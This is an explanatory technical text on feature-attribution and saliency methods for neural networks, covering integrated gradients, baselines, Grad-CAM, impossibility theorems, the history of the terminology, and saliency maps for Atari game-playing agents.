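Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus: adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. With (1, 1) as the baseline and (2, 1) as the input, the output is 1 at both ends and the gradient is zero all along the path, so the shares are (0, 0). These shares are also complete, since they add up to the change in output, 1 − 1 = 0.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Ten points at α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 are too few in the example. The slope is nonzero only at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, if we take it as 0 at the kink, which lies exactly at 0.4. The shares come out as (0.6, 0.15), which add up to 0.75 instead of 1, so completeness is a useful check on the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value, and they recommend adding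 points if the error is larger. For a translation network they used 100 to 1,000. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) reports increasing the number of points for each image from 300 to as many as 30,000 until the sum was precise enough. It also takes the gradient at the middle of each interval. In the example, ten midpoints (0.05, 0.15, …) give exactly (0.8, 0.2).

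*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes how attributions helped expose a fault in a network that predicted whether a molecule would be active against a given target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical shares even though their neighbours differed. Sundararajan and colleagues then inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, so the network could not distinguish these atoms.

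### The axioms, and how far they single out one method

Sundararajan and colleagues did not rest their case on experiments. Every test they could think of mixed up errors of the network, errors of the attribution method and side effects of altering the image. They listed properties that an attribution method ought to have and looked for a method that has them. Besides completeness, these are:

- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero share.
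- Sensitivity(b): a feature that the function does not depend on gets a share of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same shares.
- Linearity: the shares for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate shares.
- Symmetry: two features that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal shares.

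The gradient violates Sensitivity(a) when the function has levelled off, as the one-input version of the example shows. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate implementation invariance. Their proof uses two small networks that always agree:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), both outputs are 1 and integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same two answers if its denominators leave out the bias. If they include it, the rule equals gradient times input and gives (3, −1) for both networks. That version passes the test of invariance, but the inputs' shares add up to 2 instead of 1, and the remaining −1 is assigned to the biases.

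The straight line is one of many paths from the baseline to the input, and every path gives complete shares. In the two-input example, raising x₁ to 2 first and then x₂ to 1 gives (1, 0), because the output reaches its final value before x₂ changes. The opposite order gives (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry.

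They also point out that the proof does not cover averages over several paths. The Shapley-Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, averages over every order in which the features can change one at a time, and it satisfies all the same properties. Here it gives (0.75, 0.25). The two methods can differ much more. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. Shapley-Shubik gives each input half, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews later proofs and reaches a similar conclusion. Several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, which strengthens the case for it, but each proof fixes the class of methods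 and the path in advance.

For f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − 0.5·x₂) at (2, 1), the results are as follows.

| Method | What it measures | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Response to a slight change | 0 | 0 | – |
| Gradient times input | Effect of removal, estimated from the slope at (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Setting each input to zero | Effect of removing one input while the other stays | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
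| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | Share of the rise when both inputs grow together from (0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Shapley-Shubik, baseline (0, 0) | Average share over both orders of adding the inputs | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | Share of the rise from (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers differ because each row gives a different quantity. Each number is the correct value of its quantity, even the poor estimate in the second row. The first row shows whether a slightly larger x₁ would change the output, and 0.8 would mislead someone who wants to know that.

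### Choosing a baseline for images

Zero dollars is an easy baseline for an investment, but a pixel always has some brightness, so someone has to decide which brightness stands for its absence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output close to zero, such as a black image or random noise. A low output alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and the attributions would then partly describe that photograph.

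With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives no importance to a pixel that is black in the actual image, even if the network relies on it, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the example of a black camera, whose black pixels almost certainly help the network to recognise it. The problem is more serious for the skin photographs in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), because dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma and a black baseline gives the dark lesion an importance of zero. In Breakout, a gap in the wall of bricks is black background, so integrated gradients with a black baseline can credit the bricks around the gap but not the gap itself. Greydanus and colleagues could see the value estimate respond to such a gap because they blurred regions of the frame instead.

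A different colour only moves the blind spot. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) makes the point for any constant baseline: the chosen value is unimportant by definition. Other common choices hide other things:

- A blurred copy of the image leaves even areas almost unchanged, so their pixels get shares near zero, and the map favours edges and small objects.
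- The average of many frames from a game is identical to the current frame wherever nothing ever moves, so walls and borders get no share even if the agent steers by them.
- Noise rarely equals the actual pixel exactly, but the result depends on which noise pattern the program happens to draw.

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) starts from a blurred version of the image and gradually sharpens it, rather than fading the image in. The program accumulates the gradient along this path.

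The other common remedy is to average the results over many baselines. Expected gradients, the method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draws its baselines from the training images. With 200 samples per image, it highlighted black regions that integrated gradients with a black baseline had missed. The shares then add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows. However, according to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), expected gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. Averaging also doesn't help with parts of the game screen that look the same in every frame, because they match every baseline.

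The network also may not give sensible outputs along the path. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that a black image is a statistical outlier for most trained networks, and suggests there may be no baseline that suits every input and stays close to the data. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) keeps the endpoints but adapts the path, changing the least important pixels first. In the example shown, this left less noise outside the object.

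The condition that the output be near zero is harder to meet for an agent than for a classifier with a thousand classes. The action probabilities add up to 1 for any frame, including a black one, so with four actions at least one has a probability of 0.25 or more. If the agent chooses "left" with probability 0.9 on the current frame and 0.4 on a black one, the map divides the difference of 0.5 among the inputs. It does not explain why the probability of "left" is 0.4 on the black frame.

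*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) traces the confusion over baselines to the lack of an agreed measure of what it means for a feature to be missing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that each baseline has its own assumptions about what missing means, and that the choice can change the interpretation considerably. It is probably better to treat the baseline as part of the question than to search for a neutral one. This is fairly easy in a game, because an experimenter can render the same frame without the ball and use it as the baseline. Only the ball's pixels then differ, and their shares add up to the ball's effect on the output.

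### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM does without a baseline and gives up fine detail. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the channels of the last convolutional layer. These channels still record roughly where things are, and they respond to more complex patterns than single pixels do. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the derivative of the chosen output y with respect to every number in every channel, using the score before the softmax.
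2. Average the derivatives over all Z positions in channel k to get one weight for the channel, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Aᵏᵢⱼ is the channel's activation at position (i, j).
3. Add up the channels with these weights and set negative results to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The map has the same resolution as the channels, which was 14 × 14 in the classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues used and would be 9 × 9 in the Atari network. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image. Computing the map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which is much less computation than covering the image piece by piece.

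Grad-CAM's main advantage is that it distinguishes between outputs. For a photograph with a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for the outputs "cat" and "dog", whereas Grad-CAM marked the corresponding animal. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied Grad-CAM maps by guided backpropagation maps to recover details such as the cat's stripes. In a test of locating objects, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps had an error of 56.5% when the network had one guess, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from gradient saliency maps of the same network. Like the earlier contest, this test measures only whether the map falls on the object.

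Grad-CAM comes close to a true division of the output when the network averages each channel over all positions and computes its scores directly from those averages. The map before the final ReLU then adds up to the score, apart from a constant factor and any bias. Selvaraju and colleagues present Grad-CAM as a generalisation of an earlier method, CAM, which works only for such networks.

The Atari network instead has a dense layer with a separate weight for every position in every channel, so the averaging in the second step can discard the most important information. Suppose a channel responds to the ball, and a ball on the left raises the "left" logit while a ball on the right lowers it. The derivatives are positive on the left and negative on the right, so their average is close to zero and the channel almost vanishes from the map, even though the ball decides the action. The ReLU in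 the third step also removes any region that counts against the chosen action. Like gradient times input, the method depends on the slope at the actual input. If x₁ and x₂ in the two-input example were two channels with one position each, both weights would be zero at (2, 1) and the map would be blank.

### What completeness guarantees

Completeness puts the shares in the same units as the output and makes them sum to its difference from the baseline, so they can be stated as proportions. For one molecule in the chemistry application, Sundararajan and colleagues could say that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. A gradient map doesn't support such a statement because its values don't sum to any particular quantity.

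Completeness constrains only the sum of the shares, so shares of 50 and −49 satisfy it just as well as shares of 0.5 and 0.5. A share also does not measure how much the output would change if only its pixel were removed. In the two-input example, x₂ has a share of 0.2, but removing it leaves the output unchanged.

No other division would have avoided this. Ancona and colleagues define Sensitivity-n as the property that, for every set of n inputs, the inputs' shares add up to the change in the output when the whole set is removed. Completeness is the case in which the set contains all the inputs. In the example, removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.5, removing x₂ leaves it unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 1. The shares would therefore have to be 0.5 and 0 but add up to 1, which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, the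 basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation and the removal of single inputs satisfy the property for every n only if the network behaves linearly.

They also measured how far the methods fall short in practice. For each set size, they removed a hundred random sets of pixels from an image, correlated the changes in the output with the summed shares, and averaged the correlation over a thousand images from each dataset. Removing single pixels predicted the effect of small sets best, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT better captured the joint effect of many pixels. For Inception V3, a large photograph classifier, all the gradient-based methods poorly predicted whether a contribution was positive or negative. In a signed map of a large network, the difference between red and blue may therefore be less reliable than the overall pattern.

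### The impossibility theorem

People often use an attribution map to guess how a network would behave if something in the image changed. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that no general guarantee can support such guesses for a large group of methods. The theorem mainly assumes that the method is complete and linear, and that the network comes from a moderately rich class of functions, a condition neural networks easily meet. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method built on Shapley's averages, are both complete and linear.

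Under these assumptions, an attribution can be no better than random guessing for inferring the network's behaviour. Someone who ignores the network and flips a coin that comes up "yes" 70% of the time will correctly say "yes" in 70% of the cases where that is true and correctly say "no" in 30% of the others. These two rates add up to 100% for any coin. A rule for inferring behaviour from an attribution improves on guessing only if its two rates add up to more than 100%, and in the worst case over the class of networks they do not.

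Three functions of a single input show how this can happen. All of them are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 2:

- 0.5x, which is rising at x = 2;
- 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is level there;
- 2x − 3·max(0, x − 1), which climbs to 2 at x = 1 and is falling at x = 2.

With only one input, completeness forces its share to be 1 in every case, so the share doesn't show whether a slightly larger x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Linearity helps extend this argument to several inputs, where completeness fixes only the total. If a network adds up separate functions of its inputs, integrated gradients and SHAP both give each input the change in its own function from the baseline, and that function can be rising, falling or flat at the input's current value. The richness assumption allows for such functions. A strictly linear model has constant slopes, so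 its shares do reveal them wherever the input differs from the baseline.

The theorem shows that a large positive share does not prove that more of the feature would raise the output, nor does a small share prove that changing the feature would have no effect. The shares still add up correctly. The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of networks, so the maps of a particular trained agent may still predict its behaviour quite well. Showing that they do requires evidence from that agent, because completeness and linearity do not establish it.

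The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. By definition, the gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change to the actual input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then running the network repeatedly on altered inputs, which can outperform much more elaborate attribution methods. To test whether the ball's position affects the choice of "left", an experimenter can redraw the frame with the ball in twenty places and record the probability of "left" each time. This requires twenty forward passes, fewer than many integrated gradients maps need, but it doesn't reveal the influence of anything the experimenter didn't think to vary.

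Other researchers have found limits that rest on different assumptions. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues relies on functions with many linear pieces, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are closely correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here "complete" describes the ranking, not a sum of shares. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, roughly that models can perform equally well while relying on different features.

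Correlation of this kind is common in game frames. The pixels of a ball or an enemy appear and move together, so two equally good agents could respond to different edges of the same object. A ranking of single pixels may then reflect which edge the agent happened to learn during training, so measuring the importance of the whole object makes more sense.

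## How "attribution" came into use beside "saliency"

Simonyan and colleagues called their maps of derivatives "saliency maps" in 2013, and Sundararajan and colleagues called their shares of an output "attributions" in 2017. The two names don't reliably distinguish these kinds of map, because "saliency" had other technical meanings before 2013, and by the end of 2017 some researchers were using "attribution" for any method that scores importance, including the gradient.

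### Conspicuous places and expendable weights

The term "saliency map" goes back to models of human vision. Koch and Ullman (1984), in *Selecting One Among the Many*, asked how the visual system chooses where to direct its attention. Analysing complex shapes everywhere in a scene at once would take too much computation, so they assumed that the brain analyses one selected place at a time. Their model selects it in four steps:

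1. Separate maps record simple features, such as colour, orientation and direction of movement, at every location.
2. Locations that differ from their neighbours stand out in these maps. A red blob is more conspicuous among green blobs than among other red ones.
3. The saliency map combines the feature maps into a single measure of conspicuity for each location.
4. A "winner-take-all" network finds the location with the highest value and passes its properties on for closer analysis.

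Itti and Koch (2001) credit the 1985 journal version, *Shifts in selective visual attention*, with the first explicit and neurally plausible architecture for controlling visual attention. In *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998) used the same plan to build a computer system that attends to locations in order of decreasing saliency. In all these models, the map is part of the mechanism that selects a location, not an explanation of another network's decision.

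Another meaning comes from pruning, the removal of unnecessary weights from a trained network. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the training error when someone deletes that weight. Training stops near a minimum of the error, where the first derivative with respect to each weight is close to zero, so they estimated the change from the second derivative h and the weight u:

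s = hu²/2.

A weight of 0.1 with a second derivative of 400 has a saliency of 2, while a weight of 1 with a second derivative of 1 has a saliency of 0.5, so the smaller weight matters four times as much. In a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights, saliency estimates predicted the rise in error well for the first 800 or so deletions. With retraining, the researchers could delete about 1,500 weights and keep almost the same performance.

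The PET-scan maps of Mørch and colleagues use the same definition with an input voxel in place of a weight. Training does not adjust the inputs, so the first derivative with respect to a voxel need not be zero when training ends. This fits their finding that the first derivative alone gave nearly the right answer.

The term "saliency map" therefore had several meanings in the mid-1990s. In 1994, Baluja and Pomerleau used it for their input filter, which works much like attention but ranks pixels by how useful they are for the task rather than by how much they stand out. In 1995, Niebur and Koch used a saliency map to model attention in primates in *Control of Selective Visual Attention*, and Mørch and colleagues applied the term to voxels.

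The vision-science meaning of "saliency" is still in use, which causes confusion. Papers on "deep saliency" usually describe convolutional networks that predict where people will look. The saliency map in such a paper is the network's output, and researchers can check it against recorded eye movements. A saliency map of an Atari agent is an analysis of a network and should not be judged against human gaze. In Breakout, a changing score might catch a person's eye without affecting the agent's choice of action.

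The older meaning also encourages people to say that an agent "looks at" the bright regions of its map. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* uses the word "looks", in quotation marks, to explain Grad-CAM. But the convolutional layers of the Atari network apply the same filters at every position of every frame and have no step that selects where to look. A bright region therefore shows only that the chosen output depends on that part of the frame in the way the method measures.

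### Slopes and portions

The same chapter lists seven names for these methods and their results, including sensitivity map, feature relevance and feature contribution. The names came from different methods, and most originally referred to either a slope or a portion of the output.

| Name | Researchers | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation vector | Baehrens and colleagues | Slope of a class probability, with its sign |
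| Saliency | Simonyan and colleagues | Size of the slope of a class score |
| Sensitivity | Smilkov and colleagues | Slope of a class score |
| Relevance | Bach and colleagues | Portion of the output passed back through the layers |
| Contribution | Shrikumar and colleagues | Portion of the difference from a baseline |
| Attribution | Sundararajan and colleagues | Portion of the difference from a baseline, subject to stated axioms |

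"Relevance" was also used in earlier work on pruning. Le Cun and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by Mozer and Smolensky on "trimming the fat" from a network by "relevance assessment".

As the table shows, "relevance" and "contribution" expressed the idea of dividing up an output before "attribution" did. The axiomatic work of 2017 added explicit conditions that a division must satisfy. An attribution in this sense has a sign, refers to a baseline, and belongs to a set of shares with a fixed total. In the two-input example of the previous section, one input's share was 0.8 out of a total of 1. Saying that an input has "a saliency of 0.8" does not imply that the 0.8 is part of a total.

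### The Distill footnote

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in the online machine learning journal Distill in November 2017. They describe two main lines of research on making neural networks understandable. Feature visualization generates images that strongly excite a chosen part of a network, which indicates what that part responds to. They define attribution as the study of which part of an input made the network respond as it did.

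This definition includes no total, sign or baseline, so a gradient map, a Grad-CAM map and a map made with a sliding grey square would all qualify. This broad sense of "attribution" was in print within a year of the axioms that set out the narrow sense.

According to a footnote to the definition, the young field had no standard terminology and attribution had gone under many names, even "feature visualization", but recent work seemed to prefer terms like "attribution" and "saliency maps". The footnote lists both as preferred terms, so it does not show that one replaced the other. It is a cautiously worded impression without a count of papers, but it is useful evidence of how three researchers close to the subject saw the usage at the time.

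### A saliency map as one display of attribution

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) separated the two terms in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They use "attribution" for techniques that explain the relationships between neurons, and describe the saliency map as the most common interface for attribution, meaning a way to show its results.

Olah and colleagues saw two weaknesses in the usual map. A single pixel is probably the wrong unit, because its meaning depends on the pixels around it and changes with brightness or contrast. The map also shows only one class at a time, and the reader cannot examine a particular point more closely. They therefore applied attribution to the hidden layers of GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They could then ask whether a "floppy ear" that the network had detected at some position mattered for "labrador retriever",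 rather than whether the colour of a pixel did.

They estimated the effect of a hidden unit by multiplying its activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. This is gradient times input, applied to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. A layer has one such product for every position in every channel. Summing over the channels gives spatial attribution, with one number per position, and summing over the positions gives channel attribution, with one number per channel.

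A layer with two positions and two channels shows the difference. Each cell below contains an activation multiplied by its derivative.

| Position | "Floppy ear" channel | "Snout" channel | Spatial attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Right | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Channel attribution | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 (total) |

The spatial numbers show that the left side supports the class, but not which detector is responsible. The channel numbers show that the ear detector supports the class, but they make the snout detector look almost irrelevant because its positive contributions on the left nearly cancel its negative ones on the right. Olah and colleagues call both kinds of sum "extremely lossy" for this reason. In the second layer of the Atari network, spatial attribution would reduce 2,592 products to 81 numbers, and channel attribution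 to 32.

Keeping every product avoids the loss but leaves far too many numbers for a person to read. They compromised by using matrix factorisation, which finds a small number of groups of units that tend to be active together in a given image. What to factorise depends on the question. Groups from the activations describe what the network detected, groups from the gradients describe what would change its behaviour, and groups from the attributions describe what caused its present behaviour. The groups have to be computed again for each image.

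The same calculation can link one hidden layer to another. A reader can select the "floppy ear" channel and see which channels in an earlier layer contributed most to it. For spatial attribution, the researchers had to alter the gradient at the pooling layers because the unaltered gradient filled the results with noise and checkerboard patterns. They spread the signal over all the inputs to a pooling window in proportion to their activations, instead of sending it only to the largest input, so the results are not exact products of activation and derivative.

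Olah and colleagues acknowledged that recent work had found many attribution methods unreliable, and that a share can depend on the path from the baseline to the input, as it did in the two-input example. They argued that this is not a concern between adjacent layers, where the relationship is essentially linear. They had also found attribution much more consistent between high-level features and the output than between the pixels and the output. This claim rests on their experience, and the article gives no measurements for it. It is plausible because a path from a late layer to the output passes through fewer nonlinear steps, but it would have to be tested separately for a policy network.

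### Why the word may have spread

The Distill footnote does not say why recent work preferred its two terms. Three explanations seem plausible, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The best-supported explanation is that "attribution" names a quantity, so it can be used for the many inputs that have no natural picture, whereas "saliency map" names a picture. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to molecules and translated sentences as well as photographs, and the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes pixel attribution as a special case of feature attribution, whose features may also be words or entries in a table. A list of channel attributions is not a map either. These examples show that the newer word was convenient, but not that researchers chose it for that reason.

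Perhaps "attribution" spread because it applies easily to hidden units. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is good evidence that people used it this way, but the article appeared after the footnote had recorded the preference. "Saliency" was also applied inside networks. Le Cun and colleagues had used it for weights almost three decades earlier, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* itself draws saliency maps over hidden layers.

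There is only weak evidence that anyone switched from "saliency" to "attribution" to avoid confusion with models of human attention, though the confusion is real and would have been a sensible reason to switch. The footnote lists "saliency maps" beside "attribution" among the terms that recent work seemed to prefer, with no warning about the other meaning, and many writers have continued to use the two terms together.

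### Whether one word replaced the other

Later texts suggest that "attribution" became a common name for the family of methods, while "saliency map" continued to mean the picture, the gradient method, or both. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 20* (2024) is titled "Feature Attribution Methods" and covers saliency maps as one of its topics. A summary of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python* (2023) mentions "gradient-based attribution methods, such as saliency maps". "Saliency maps" can also be the broader term, as in a reference page titled *Saliency Maps* that lists the papers on relevance propagation and axiomatic attribution among its sources.

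Other writers treat the words as equivalent. Metrics Lab's *Interpretable Deep Learning Part II* (2020) refers to "feature attribution methods, or saliency methods". Khakzar's *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* (2023) defines the goal of attribution as identifying the salient input features. Lecture slides from Politecnico di Torino (April 2026) use "saliency maps", "relevance scores" and "pixel attribution maps" for what SmoothGrad computes or averages.

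Some titles still use the older term without "attribution". Bau (2024) called a chapter on interpreting deep networks *Salience Maps*. Sankaran's course notes of April 2026, *Saliency Maps*, use the term for any set of pixel importance scores. In research on game-playing agents, Huber and colleagues put "saliency maps" in the title of their 2021 benchmark.

The successive versions of Christoph Molnar's textbook show particularly clearly that the newer term "attribution" did not simply replace the older "saliency". An early draft, *Chapter 7. Neural Network Interpretation*, announced a chapter called "Feature Attribution". *Interpretable Machine Learning (Second Edition)* used the title "Pixel Attribution (Saliency Maps)", which also appears in the outline of a later edition. The current online chapter is called "Saliency Maps", but its web address still contains "pixel attribution" and its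 first sentence still begins with "Pixel attribution methods".

These examples show that both words remain in use, but not how often people use each. A reader who finds either word on a map of an agent still has to check the method. The numbers in a map labeled "attribution" may be shares of a total or plain derivatives, and only shares support a statement such as "the ball accounts for 60% of the change from the baseline".

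### Training data, components and graphs

Once "attribution" no longer implied a picture of the input, researchers could use it for dividing responsibility among almost anything. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already proposed extending it to training examples. It drew on Koh and Liang's (2017) method for estimating how individual training examples influence a network's output, and suggested asking which examples had caused the "floppy ear" detectors to fire. This kind of work is now called data attribution. Researchers typically ask how an output would change if they retrained the network without a particular example.

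Component attribution similarly estimates how the output would change if part of the network, such as a convolutional filter, were removed. This is close to what Le Cun and colleagues called saliency, except that they measured the change in the training error. The effects of removing each part need not add up to the output, so much of this work uses "attribution" in the broad sense.

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced for language models in 2025, are closer to the narrow sense. The method replaces part of the model with a substitute whose units are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, the graph shows the active units, with an arrow from each to the units it affects. The number on an arrow is the activation of the unit it starts from multiplied by a weight, and the method holds the attention patterns fixed so that these effects are linear. The numbers on the arrows into a unit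 therefore add up to that unit's input, apart from constants. These numbers describe the substitute rather than the original model, so the graph also needs extra nodes for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.

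## Adapting the maps to agents that act

A saliency map for an image classifier usually explains the score of the predicted class. An agent has several outputs that a map could explain, such as logits, action probabilities, Q-values and the value estimate. Some networks also compute an advantage, which is the Q-value of an action minus the value of the state. Maps of these outputs can differ for the same frame, so researchers who adapted saliency maps to agents had to choose which output to explain as well as how to compute the map.

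### Which output to map

A probability is the most natural choice for a policy, but its map fades as the agent becomes certain, as the case of two actions showed. With any number of actions, the derivative of a probability π with respect to its own logit z is

∂π/∂z = π(1 − π).

The derivative of an action's softmax probability π with respect to its own logit is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at π = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at π = 0.99. Suppose a ball affects the "left" logit equally strongly in two frames and affects no other logit. If the probability of "left" is 0.5 in the first frame and 0.99 in the second, the ball is about 25 times fainter in the second frame's probability map. A video with a single colour scale would therefore go dark whenever the agent had a clear preference.

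A logit map doesn't fade, but it can mark regions that raise every logit equally. Mapping the difference between two logits, such as "left" minus "right", avoids both problems. However, someone has to choose the alternative action, and a map of "left" minus "stay" may look different.

A Q-value can depend far more on the state than on the action. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports that, for an agent trained on Seaquest, the best action's Q-value exceeded the second best by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. A region that raised every Q-value by 1.5 would therefore shift the chosen action's Q-value by almost 40 times the average gap without changing the choice.

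The value estimate can depend on different regions of the frame from the policy. In the Atari network, the actor and the critic take separate weighted sums of the same 256 units, so a region can affect one without affecting the other. An A3C agent's critic does not help choose actions after training, so a value map shows what the agent's reward forecast depends on and does not directly explain its action. Greydanus and colleagues found that the most salient regions for the actor were generally very different from those for the critic. In one frame of Space Invaders, the actor's map marked the next alien to shoot, while the critic's map still marked one the agent had just destroyed.

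### Separate maps for value and advantage

Wang and colleagues built a network that separates the two parts of a Q-value. After shared convolutional layers, their dueling network splits into two streams of dense layers. One stream outputs the state value V and the other an advantage A for each of the n actions. The last step combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (1/n) Σ A(s, a′).

With V = 15 and advantages of 0.06, 0.02 and −0.02, the Q-values are 15.04, 15.00 and 14.96. To map the streams separately, Wang and colleagues applied the gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues to each:

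M_V = |∂V/∂s| and M_A = |∂A(s, a*)/∂s|,

where s is the stack of input frames and a* is the action with the highest advantage. Later papers call these Jacobian saliency maps.

Wang and colleagues show the maps for two moments of Enduro, a racing game in which the player must avoid other cars. With no car close ahead, the value map marked the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage map was nearly empty. With a car immediately in front, the advantage map marked that car. This fits the game, since steering matters little on an empty road. But they presented the maps as illustrations and did not test them, for example by removing the car and measuring the two outputs.

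The separation is also not quite complete. The network's last step subtracts the average advantage, so anything that raises all the advantages equally cancels out. If the map uses the advantage stream's output before that subtraction, it can still mark regions that have no effect on the choice. Differentiating A(s, a*) minus the average advantage would remove those regions from the map.

### Blurring parts of the frame

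Greydanus and colleagues turned to perturbation because they found Jacobian maps of agents hard to interpret. A gradient can point toward changes that lack physical meaning, such as a faint speckle over the whole screen. They measured the effect of a change that a person can picture, a loss of detail in one place:

1. Blur the whole current frame I with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 3 pixels. Call the result A.
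2. Mix the blurred and original frames around the point (i, j): Φ = I·(1 − M) + A·M, multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask M is a Gaussian bump with a variance of 25. It falls to 61% of its peak 5 pixels from the centre and to 14% at 10 pixels.
3. Run the network on Φ and compare its outputs with those for the original frame.
4. Repeat for every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the screen.

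The score for the policy is half the squared change in the logits z, and the score for the value estimate V has the same form:

S_π = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)² and S_V = ½ (V − V′)².

The researchers note that logits gave sharper maps than probabilities, as expected from the factor π(1 − π) when an agent is confident. They also point out that the change in logits approximates a derivative in the direction of the blur, and suggest that restricting it to this direction makes the maps easier to interpret. Their comparison with Jacobian maps is visual, so it is better evidence for readability than for faithfulness.

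Because the score squares the changes in the logits, it loses their sign and exaggerates contrast, so a region with twice the effect looks four times as bright. The score also counts changes common to all actions, which don't affect the policy. Suppose the logits for "left", "right" and "stay" are 2, 1 and 0, which gives "left" a probability of 0.67. If blurring one region lowers every logit by 1, its score is ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, although the policy is unchanged. If blurring a second region changes the logits to 1.5, 1.5 and 0, its score is only ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, although the probability of "left" drops to 0.45. The map would show the first region six times as bright as the second, even though only the second affects the decision.

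The blur also changes small objects more than large ones. A single bright pixel on a black background keeps only about 2% of its brightness, so blurring a tiny ball nearly erases it. The middle of a wide, evenly coloured wall hardly changes. Part of the difference in brightness between a ball and a wall on the saliency map may therefore come from how much the blur altered each.

### Removing whole objects

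People describe a game in terms of ghosts and pellets, not pixels. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, therefore computed one score for each object. Their program finds the objects by template matching: it slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and records where the match is close. It then paints each object over with the background colour and computes

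w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a),

where a is the chosen action and s₀ is the frame without the object. A positive w means that the object raises the expected reward, and a negative w means that the reward estimate improves when the object disappears. The sign is an advantage over the squared scores because it separates a pellet from a ghost.

In a frame of Ms. Pac-Man, the gradient map of an agent moving right was a vague cloud, while the object map showed the relevant objects in different shades. Iyer and colleagues also tested whether 40 people could use the object maps. Each participant watched a five-second clip and judged whether three maps belonged to it. Half of the maps did. Average accuracy was 61%, against 50% for guessing, and rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. So people could get some information from the maps, but not much without practice.

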